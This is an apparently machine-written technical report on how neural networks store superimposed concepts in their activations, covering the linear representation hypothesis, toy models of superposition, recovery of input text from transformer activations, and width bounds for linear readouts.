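# Reading and changing superimposed concepts in the activations of neural networks

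## What it means for concepts to be superimposed in an activation

A neural network uses superposition when it stores more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. Each concept has its own direction in the space of the network's internal states, and the network carries the sum of the directions for the concepts in the current input. Because there are more concepts than numbers, the directions have to overlap, so reading or changing one concept in the sum may also pick up or disturb others.

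### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training on examples sets the weights. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of d numbers called the activation vector, h, where d is the width.

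Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. In the same way, d numbers specify a point or an arrow in a space of d dimensions, which is why people talk about "directions". To compare two arrows, we multiply their lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results, which gives their inner product. For arrows of length 1, the inner product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite ways.

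Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. So the activation vector at a given position is the embedding of the token there plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

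Attention layers and MLP layers alternate, each adding to the residual stream. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes information from the vectors at some positions and adds it to the vector at another. For example, a head can add to the vector at "was" the information that the subject, six words earlier, was singular. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It passes the vector through a large set of neurons and adds their combined output to the stream.

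The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Elhage and colleagues put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream's individual entries are not special, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Looking at a single entry is therefore unlikely to be informative, so researchers look for directions instead.

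### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about what the vector consists of. Let z_i be the strength of concept i on some input: how far the text has the property "is in French", say, with zero for a text that lacks it. Let a_i be a fixed vector, the concept direction. Then, at least approximately,

h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_N a_N,

or h = Σ z_i a_i for short, where N is the number of concepts. The notation comes from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, who treat each z_i as a function of the text alone, so that "is a question" is a property of a sentence whether or not any network represents it. Deciding whether a text is sarcastic may take a great deal of nonlinear computation. The hypothesis concerns only the last step, from the strengths to the vector, and says that this step is a weighted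 sum with the same directions on every input.

The idea predates transformers and goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier programs learned for single words. Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have a direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took the hypothesis as a working assumption for a much larger system, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a direction in its residual stream that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

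*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that linear storage suits neural networks because each layer begins by taking weighted sums. A neuron in the next layer can therefore respond to a linearly stored concept in a single step, whereas a concept stored nonlinearly would need several. This makes it plausible that networks store concepts linearly but doesn't prove it, and there are apparent exceptions, such as the months of the year, which seem to lie on a circle rather than along one line.

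It is also unclear what counts as a concept. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a concept as "cat", which seems wrong. Restricting concepts to properties that people understand would leave out any that a network has discovered and people have not. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a concept as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The definition still matters, because whether a representation is linear depends on the list of concepts one starts from.

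### Overlap and recoverability

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Once N exceeds d, at least two concept directions overlap. Suppose someone estimates z_i by taking the inner product of h with a readout direction b_i. The result is

⟨b_i, h⟩ = z_i ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ + Σ z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩, summing over all j other than i.

The first term is the wanted signal, and the second is interference, the error that other active concepts cause because their directions overlap with the readout.

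Overlap alone doesn't show that an activation stores concepts, since ten thousand arrows drawn at random in a plane also overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by two conditions. First, every concept in the set must have a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other concept in the set. Second, a single decoder must recover every concept in the set to a stated accuracy, where a decoder is any procedure that takes h and returns estimates of the strengths. The paper measures accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of z_i. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

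The two conditions can hold even for two concepts in two dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), who adopt the definition in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore count the recoverable concepts per dimension separately. Here, "superposition" means that this ratio exceeds 1, so there are more recoverable concepts than dimensions, and their directions overlap.

Superposition is often confused with polysemanticity, which is easier to observe. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition became popular as an explanation of such neurons, but they also occur without it. For example, suppose two concepts in two dimensions have directions a_1 = (1, 0) and a_2 = (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one concept. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both concepts.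 Yet the inner product of the two directions is still zero, and ⟨a_1, h⟩ still returns z_1 exactly. As Shi and colleagues note, polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, whereas inner products between directions stay the same under any rotation.

The term "distributed representation" is similarly ambiguous in the older neuroscience and deep learning literature. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with sixteen items, made from four shapes in four colours. A network could use sixteen neurons, one per item. It could use eight, four for shape and four for colour, which is "distributed" in the sense that each item is a combination of independent parts. Or it could represent each item as a binary number using four neurons, which is "distributed" in the sense that there are more items than neurons. Only the binary code resembles superposition, and it works only when one item appears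 at a time.

### Three concepts in a plane

The smallest example with some geometry has three directions in two dimensions (N = 3, d = 2). The directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and a_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two is −0.5. Strengths are zero or positive.

If only concept 1 is active, at strength 1, then h = a_1, and the inner products of h with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negatives with zero gives 1, 0, 0, which are the correct strengths of the three concepts. The same method works for either of the other concepts and at any strength, so two dimensions can represent three concepts without error when only one is active at a time.

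If all three are active at strength 1, the three arrows cancel and h = (0, 0), the same vector as when none are active. No decoder can tell these two cases apart from h alone. Likewise, strengths of 2, 1 and 1 give the same vector as 1, 0 and 0.

When only concepts 1 and 2 are active, each at strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Clipping gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right concepts but at half their strength. Another decoder subtracts the smallest of the three inner products from each of them and divides by 1.5, which gives the correct strengths of 1, 1 and 0. This procedure is exact whenever at least one of the three concepts is absent. Whether these three concepts are recoverable therefore depends on which combinations occur and which decoder is allowed. Later sections cover the widths that different decoders need as N and k grow, where k, the sparsity, is the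 largest number of concepts active at once.

### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues set out to test whether training produces arrangements such as three arrows at 120 degrees without anyone designing them. They trace the term "superposition" to Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a superposition of one vector for each sense. Researchers still lacked a network in which they could check this claim against known concepts.

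They generated artificial inputs, each a list of N strengths z_i. Each strength was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed this list to d numbers, h = Σ z_i a_i, and then estimated each z_i as ⟨a_i, h⟩ plus a learned constant, with negative results set to zero. Training adjusted the directions a_i and the constants to reduce the squared error, which was weighted more heavily for some concepts than for others. For comparison, they also trained a linear version without the clipping at zero.

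The linear version stored the d most important concepts at right angles and dropped the rest, regardless of sparsity. The clipped version did the same as long as most strengths were nonzero, but it stored more concepts when inputs were sparser. With five concepts and two dimensions, it stored two concepts when inputs were dense, four when each strength was zero 80% of the time, and all five at 90%. The four were arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows, and the five as a pentagon.

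The triangle shows why. When concepts are rare, most inputs contain none of them or just one. On those inputs, clipping removes the interference from negative inner products, and a slightly negative constant can also remove small positive interference. Adding another concept then increases the error mainly on the rare inputs where overlapping concepts appear together, but reduces it whenever the extra concept appears alone. Without clipping, the interference stays in the estimates, and adding a concept never reduces the overall error. Real concepts can be very rare. The paper gives the example of people of modest fame, whom a language model has information about even though their names must make up much less than one in a million tokens.

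Larger runs trained networks to represent 400 equally important concepts in 30 dimensions. The share of a dimension that each concept gets is |a_i|² divided by the sum of the squared inner products of all the concept directions, including a_i, with the unit vector along a_i. For the triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. In the trained networks the shares clustered at particular fractions: three quarters (tetrahedra), two thirds (triangles), one half (opposite pairs), and two fifths (pentagons). Changes between arrangements were abrupt. In a separate experiment, networks trained to compute absolute values also handled more concepts than they had neurons, which suggests that networks can do some computation without first separating the concepts in the sum.

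The basic findings are solid, since researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of them. Redwood also reported that the boundaries between regimes look quite different with other nonlinear functions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) claims to fully characterise the geometry that forms in this setting. It is much less certain how much of this holds in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real models too, but suspected that the neat polytopes were partly an artefact of the toy model.

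That suspicion looks justified, mainly because most of the toy experiments made concepts independent of one another. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real text, using data on which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia. When the network had few dimensions, it placed related words close together instead of spreading them apart. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so the estimate for one often improves when its readout also picks up the other. This interference helps as long as the usual correlations hold for the given input.

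How much two concepts interfere with each other depends on more than the overlap between their directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes scoring each pair by multiplying three quantities: the overlap (inner product) of the directions, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs. A pair with an overlap of 0.5 that is active together on one input in a thousand, with an average product of 4, scores 0.002. A pair with an overlap of 0.02 that is active together on one input in ten, with an average product of 1, gets the same score. A pair that is never active together scores zero, even if its directions overlap heavily.

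### Four claims about a concept

We can inspect the directions in the toy models directly, but nobody has a list of the concepts in a trained language model or their directions. A statement such as "the model represents deception" can also mean several things, which need different evidence. Four of these meanings matter in the rest of this report.

- A concept is present in h if some decoder estimates its strength better than a guess that ignores h.
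- It is readable if a decoder of a stated kind, for instance a single inner product, recovers its strength accurately.
- It is identified if someone has found its own direction, a_i.
- It is used if intervening on it changes the network's behaviour through the claimed route.

An activation can contain a concept that a linear readout recovers poorly. Suppose two concepts, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension as opposites, so that h = z_1 − z_2, and each is active independently on 1% of inputs. Clipping negative values of h to zero recovers z_1 with an R² of about 0.99, and doing the same to −h recovers z_2 equally well. The best linear estimate reaches an R² of only 0.5 for each, and Shi and colleagues show that it stays at 0.5 however rare the concepts become. Both concepts are present, but whether they count as readable depends on the decoder, so a poor score from a linear readout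 is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

Reading a concept accurately does not identify its direction either. Garg and colleagues make the point with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. Suppose a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). The readout b_cat = (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with a_cat and 0 with a_happy, so it measures "cat" perfectly, but it points about 37 degrees away from a_cat. Adding b_cat to h in place of a_cat would raise "cat" by 1.56 and lower "happy" by 0.94. If the network's output then changed, part of the change could have come through "happy", which is why the definition of "used" includes the route.

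The survey by Shi and colleagues has six levels, two more than this list. At one of the extra levels, a reconstruction can replace h without changing the network's behaviour. At the other, an account of the concepts correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Shi and colleagues caution against assuming that each level implies those below it. For example, a later layer may use a concept even if no decoder of the chosen kind accurately recovers its strength.

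Templeton and colleagues found directions in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to text about lying and deception, and changing the activations along them changed what the model wrote. They still warned against inferring much from the existence of such directions, since a model can represent lies, or be able to lie, without lying.

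## How much information one activation carries

A single activation vector from a transformer almost always determines the whole text that produced it, and therefore every property of that text, whether or not the model uses that property. So if we allow any decoder, almost every concept in the text counts as present in the vector.

### The counting limit

A vector can hold only a limited amount of information because a computer stores each of its numbers in a fixed number of bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits, so the vector can encode at most about 3,900 tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) compares its experimental results with this bound.

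The ceiling applies to arbitrary strings of tokens. Ordinary prose is predictable, so a decoder that can predict much of the text needs fewer bits per token and could recover a longer passage. Noise reduces the length that can be recovered. Shi and colleagues give the general formula: if each of d numbers lies between −R and R, and differences smaller than δ are lost, the vector carries at most d log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. With d = 4,096, R = 10 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 45,000 bits.

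A list of active concepts needs much less information. Suppose a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active on some input. Specifying which 100 takes about 1,470 bits, and recording each one's strength with 8 bits takes another 800. The total is under 4% of the activation's 65,536 bits, so raw capacity is unlikely to limit the number of concepts in superposition, although recovering the concepts is harder than storing them.

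### Whether different texts get different vectors

A ceiling on what a vector can hold doesn't show what a network puts into it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost never produce the same final-layer vector at the last token. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The result holds even though some parts of a transformer discard information when considered alone. Normalisation, for instance, rescales each vector to a standard size, so vectors that differ only in length come out the same.

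The proof takes two different prompts and defines D(θ) as the squared distance between their vectors, where θ stands for all the network's weights. The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so D is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² − 1 is zero at only two points on a line. Finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can choose weights for which the layers add nothing, so that the last vector is the embedding of the last token plus a code for its position. If they differ earlier, we can set one attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position.

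Random initial weights have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. Gradient descent also has zero probability of moving them into it in any finite number of steps, because each step is a smooth map that is locally reversible almost everywhere, so it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but not flatten it to zero volume. The two prompts therefore still have different vectors after training with probability one. This holds for all pairs of prompts up to a given length at once, because there are only finitely many. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

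Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. No two vectors came within their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. A random sample contains few near-duplicates, which are the most likely to collide, so they ran a harder test on two smaller models. They took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended each token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time. They again found no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

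The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and gives no minimum distance between vectors. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, some pairs of sequences that differ only at the end have final vectors that become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Once the distance between the vectors falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, the model cannot tell the sequences apart. Measurements on Gemma 7B show this effect. Some sequences must also share a vector because, beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible sequences than 16-bit vectors of width 4,096.

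Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits, but this doesn't test the effect of storing the activations themselves at low precision. The evidence supports a weaker version of the theorem, in which the last vector identifies almost any ordinary prompt of moderate length, though not every possible prompt.

### Recovering the text

Although a vector belongs to only one text, we still need a way to find that text. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for this, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the activation vector at every prompt position in one layer. It works as follows.

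1. Start with an empty text at the first position.
2. Append a candidate token to the text recovered so far, run the model, and compare the resulting vector at this position with the observed one.
3. If the two match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another candidate.
4. Stop when every position has a token.

The method relies on a transformer of this kind computing the vector at position t only from the tokens up to t. Once the earlier tokens are known, only the token at t is left to identify. Recovering a prompt of T tokens therefore takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, rather than a search through every possible prompt. In practice, the method uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. Recovery still works with noise if the error in each vector is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any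 two candidates.

SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered every 10-token prompt after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

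The theorem is about one vector, but the algorithm uses one vector per position. At each step, the algorithm already has the preceding text, so it only needs the vector to identify the next token, which takes at most 17 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied a different search on the same kind of data, with 10-token prompts and GPT-2 Small's last-layer vectors at every position. Their method adjusts an artificial input vector by gradient descent until the model's output at that position matches the observed vector. It then tests the real tokens whose embeddings are closest to the artificial vector. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered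 97.5%. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison of the two methods and ran at least 27 times faster.

Most errors came from the search, and the correct token was usually near the top of the candidate list. The search most often missed "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie in a crowded region. Names, digits and technical terms were much easier to recover. Since these are often the sensitive parts of a text, Słowikowski and Majewski recommend protecting last-layer activations as carefully as the text itself.

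### Packing a passage into one vector

Kuratov and colleagues tested how much text a single vector can hold. They placed one adjustable vector in front of a language model's input, froze the model's weights, and optimised the vector until the model reproduced a chosen passage. With Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The limit was the same for books the model had probably trained on and for fan fiction published after its release, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

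For random words the limit was only 792 tokens, but the vector carried a similar amount of information in both cases. Kuratov and colleagues calculated that it reduced the model's total uncertainty about the passage by about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. Both figures are about 7% of the 65,536 bits that the vector could hold in principle. Books allow longer passages because the model can predict much of the text without the vector.

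They counted a passage as a success if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the true preceding tokens each time. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the last 1% matters, because a mistake in the first or second token throws off everything after it when the model generates the passage by itself. In one set of runs, vectors that passed the 99% test reproduced less than 1% of the passage this way. Tarasov and colleagues instead added one token at a time and continued only while reproduction was perfect. Under this stricter test, Llama 3.1 8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, so the original estimate was roughly right.

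These vectors are very different from the activations that arise when a model reads text. An ordinary input vector is the embedding of one token, whereas the optimiser can put its vector anywhere in the space and may take thousands of steps to find a good position. Many different vectors can also encode the same passage. When Kuratov and colleagues optimised several vectors for one passage from different starting points, the results were often no more similar to each other than to vectors for other passages. Points on the line between two solutions reproduced the passage with errors.

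The optimised vectors also disrupt the model. Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of the text it encoded and tested Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible of four continuations. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On a benchmark that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. Preventing the first several layers from attending to the optimised vector restored accuracy on HellaSwag but left the model unable to reproduce the passage. The experiments therefore measure how much a model can unpack from a vector designed for the purpose, not how much it packs into its own vectors.

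### Layers, positions and text not yet written

Before the first layer, a vector holds the embedding of one token, which carries at most 17 bits. Attention then adds content from earlier positions, layer by layer, but never from later ones. In "the bank of the river", the vector at "river" can reflect the whole phrase, but the vector at "bank" cannot reflect "river" at any layer.

Taken together, the vectors at all positions cannot gain information about the text from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its output from them alone. This follows from the data processing inequality. A single position can gain information, because attention moves content to it. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between last-token vectors rose from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.129 in the middle and 0.62 at the end. This is consistent with a single position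 gaining information, but it is weak evidence about how much content accumulates, because distances also grow if the vectors get longer.

How much a vector can reveal about text not yet written depends on how the program chooses tokens. The last-layer vector determines the probabilities of the next token. If the program draws a token at random, a decoder cannot tell from the vector which one it will draw. If the program always takes the most probable token, the text so far fixes the entire continuation. A vector that identifies the text so far therefore identifies the continuation too, since a decoder could recover that text, run the model on it, and read off the continuation.

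When a model is about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the vector at the end of the first line already contains the rhyme in this sense, even if the model doesn't start computing it until several tokens later. To find out whether the model has already chosen the word, we need a decoder that can't compute the rhyme itself.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the decoder part of the definition. Choose a class V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(z_i | h) be the lowest average surprise, −log₂ of the probability given to the true value of z_i, that any predictor in V achieves when it sees h. Let H_V(z_i | ∅) be the lowest that any achieves without seeing h. The usable information is the difference:

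I_V(h → z_i) = H_V(z_i | ∅) − H_V(z_i | h).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is the ordinary Shannon mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, then in suitable units it equals the R² of the best linear readout times the variance of z_i. Restricting V also makes the quantity easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of estimates from a finite sample, whereas Shannon information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data.

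Their main illustration is an encrypted message. It carries as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the original message, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though no computation can create Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that, similarly, a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form may hold a lot of information about it but little that a simple decoder can use.

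For example, suppose one entry of h is +1 if the first clause of a sentence is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present, and another entry does the same for the second clause. All four combinations are equally common. The concept "the tenses match" is true when the product of the two entries is +1, so h contains the full 1 bit of information about it. But a linear classifier can do no better than assign a probability of 50% every time, so its usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the entries and writes the result along a separate direction, this computation raises the linear classifier's usable information to 1 bit without changing the total information.

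In the compression experiments, the number of tokens a model could reproduce from a single vector depended heavily on the decoder. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first few layers, retrained each shortened model briefly, and repeated their procedure. The model could reproduce 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, and 400 with four, compared with 1,438 for the full model. The vector had 4,096 dimensions in every case.

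Even when a source is identifiable in theory, the available search methods may not find it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the injectivity result from activations to a model's output probabilities. They instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. With unlimited data, no other instruction would fit those sequences as well as the true one. But seven existing search methods, given 20 attempts each, never found an instruction that named the animal, while the researchers' own method, designed for the task, succeeded in 18 of 20.

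Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe fails to find something in the last vector, the reason cannot be that the information is missing. That is correct within the limits of precision. But the information is there whether or not the network represents the concept, so finding it with a sufficiently powerful decoder is no evidence that the network does. Their theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Such a network's last vector identifies the prompt, and therefore whether the prompt is sarcastic, although the network has learned nothing about sarcasm. The prompt itself contains the same information.

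Restricting the decoder makes the question informative again, and the most relevant restriction is to what the rest of the network can compute from h. The next layer can use a linearly readable concept immediately, but a concept that requires reconstructing the prompt is available only if the remaining layers reconstruct it.

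## What a linear readout can recover and what it cannot

Linear readouts, which each take a single inner product with h, can recover far more concepts than there are dimensions if only a few concepts are active at a time. The number that can be active depends on whether the readouts have to work for every combination of active concepts or only for most of them.

### The error in a single reading

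A real activation is unlikely to be exactly a weighted sum of concept directions. If ξ stands for whatever the sum leaves out, then h = Σ z_j a_j + ξ, and the earlier formula for a reading gains a third term, noise:

⟨b_i, h⟩ = z_i ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ + Σ z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ + ⟨b_i, ξ⟩, summing over all j other than i.

We can scale b_i so that ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1, which makes the first term equal to the concept's strength. The overlaps between concept directions, ⟨a_i, a_j⟩, don't appear in the formula. For the interference to be small, b_i has to be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' directions, though a_i doesn't have to be.

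In the "cat" and "happy" example from Garg and colleagues, the two concept directions overlap by 0.6, but b_cat = (1, −0.75) still reads "cat" without interference, and b_happy = (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy". However, the overlap makes both readouts more sensitive to noise. Each has length 1.25, so noise that is equally large in every direction causes 25% more error than it would if the concepts were orthogonal.

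Garg and colleagues also show that a high cosine between two concept directions (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) is not enough to establish that the concepts interfere. A simple version of their construction starts with nearly orthogonal vectors c_1, …, c_N of length 1 and adds two more, u and v, orthogonal to each other and to all the rest. Let the concept directions be a_i = c_i + 3u and the readouts be b_i = c_i + 3v. Then ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ = ⟨c_i, c_j⟩, so the readings are as good as they would be with the c_i alone. Yet any two concept directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each readout has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own concept's direction. This works only because the vectors are long. If every a_i and b_i has length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each b_i must nearly coincide with a_i, and different concepts must be nearly orthogonal.

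### Two concepts in one dimension

Once N exceeds d, no choice of readouts removes all the interference. The smallest case is two concepts represented by opposite directions in one dimension, h = z_1 − z_2. Shi and colleagues compare a linear readout with clipping for this case. Let each concept be independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

The best linear estimate of z_1 is p + h/2. Its R² is the squared correlation between z_1 and h. Their covariance and the variance of z_1 are both p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so R² = 1/2 at every p. When p is small, the estimate is about 0.5 if only concept 1 is active and about −0.5 if only concept 2 is active. A larger multiple of h would move the first estimate closer to the true value of 1 but the second further from the true value of 0.

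Clipping h at zero gives the right answer for z_1 unless both concepts are active, in which case h = 0 and the decoder misses them. This happens with probability p² and causes an error of 1, so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

Clipping explains about 95% of the variance at p = 0.05 and half at p = 1/3. For more frequent concepts, the linear estimate is better than clipping.

The limit of 1/2 is a special case of a more general limit. Shi and colleagues show that if N concepts in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readouts explain on average at most d/N of the variance. Sparsity doesn't raise this limit, because the squared error of a linear readout depends only on averages, variances and correlations. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 0.4%.

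R² is a harsh measure for rare concepts, so a linear readout with a low R² can still be useful. A concept that is active at strength 1 on one input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. An error of 0.1 on every input would give an R² of about −99, yet a threshold at 0.5 would still classify every input correctly. Most theoretical results therefore use a different criterion, either that no reading is off by more than a set amount or that a threshold finds the right concepts.

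### How small the overlaps can be

Suppose that each concept direction has length 1 and also serves as its own readout, so b_i = a_i. The squared overlaps then have a minimum total:

Σ ⟨a_i, a_j⟩² ≥ N(N − d)/d, summing over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

The lower bound on the total squared overlap follows from the N × N matrix of inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes, add up to N. At most d of them are nonzero, because the vectors have only d dimensions. The squared entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and this sum is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, at N²/d. Subtracting N for the diagonal leaves a bound of N²/d − N on the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. For the three arrows at 120 degrees, the bound is 9/2 − 3 = 1.5, which is exactly the total for six ordered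 pairs with a squared overlap of 0.25 each.

For N concept directions in d dimensions, the average squared overlap between pairs is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)), or about 1/d when there are many more concepts than dimensions. At least one pair must overlap by the square root of the exact bound or more, a result known as the Welch bound. In 4,096 dimensions, typical overlaps are about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, whether there are a hundred thousand concepts or a million. Random directions come close to the minimum average squared overlap.

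If k concepts are active at strength 1 in d dimensions and their overlaps with the readout have random signs, the overlaps partly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting interference as about √(k/d). With 100 active concepts and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. If the interference follows a normal distribution and someone reads a million concepts, a threshold of 0.5 produces false alarms for 0.07% of the absent concepts, or nearly 700 false alarms alongside 100 real concepts. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false alarms to about four but misses about three of the 100 real concepts.

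### The width that each decoder needs

Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums of them. Here the list holds the N strengths, and the weighted sums are the d entries of h. When N exceeds d, infinitely many lists produce the same h, but there may be only one sparse list among them. If two different lists each have at most k nonzero entries, their difference has at most 2k, so they give different activations as long as no nonzero list with at most 2k nonzero entries produces h = 0.

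The standard way to ensure this is the restricted isometry property, which requires |h|² to stay close to the sum of the squared strengths for every such sparse list. A decoder called basis pursuit can then find the right list by picking, from all the lists that produce h, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Results from 2006 show that with suitable random directions, a width of order k log(N/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse list exactly. Likewise, the decoder for the three arrows that subtracted the smallest inner product returned the strengths with the smallest sum, out of all the nonnegative strengths that could have produced h.

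Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas a linear readout uses the same b_i every time. Garg and colleagues studied how much width is needed under this restriction to keep the errors of all N readings below ε for every combination of up to k active concepts with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log N is enough, and that at least order (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary.

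The proof that k² log N dimensions are enough gives each concept a random direction and uses that same direction to read it. With that many dimensions, all pairs of directions very probably overlap by less than ε/k. If at most k concepts are active, the interference in any reading is then less than k × ε/k = ε.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of a_i and b_i, including unusual ones like the construction with u and v.

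1. Put the inner products ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ into an N × N matrix. For the readings to be accurate, its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d.
2. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a matrix of low rank with ones on the diagonal must have a sizeable entry somewhere off it. Apply this to every group of about N/4k concepts. If d is too small, every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
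3. Draw a link between the concepts in each interfering pair. A theorem by Turán shows that there must be a great many links if every group of this size contains one. It follows that some readout picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other concepts.
4. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. When those k concepts are fully active together, the error exceeds ε.

The width needed for a linear readout grows quadratically with k, the number of concepts active at once, but only logarithmically with N, the total number of concepts. For a fixed k, the number of linearly readable concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the width.

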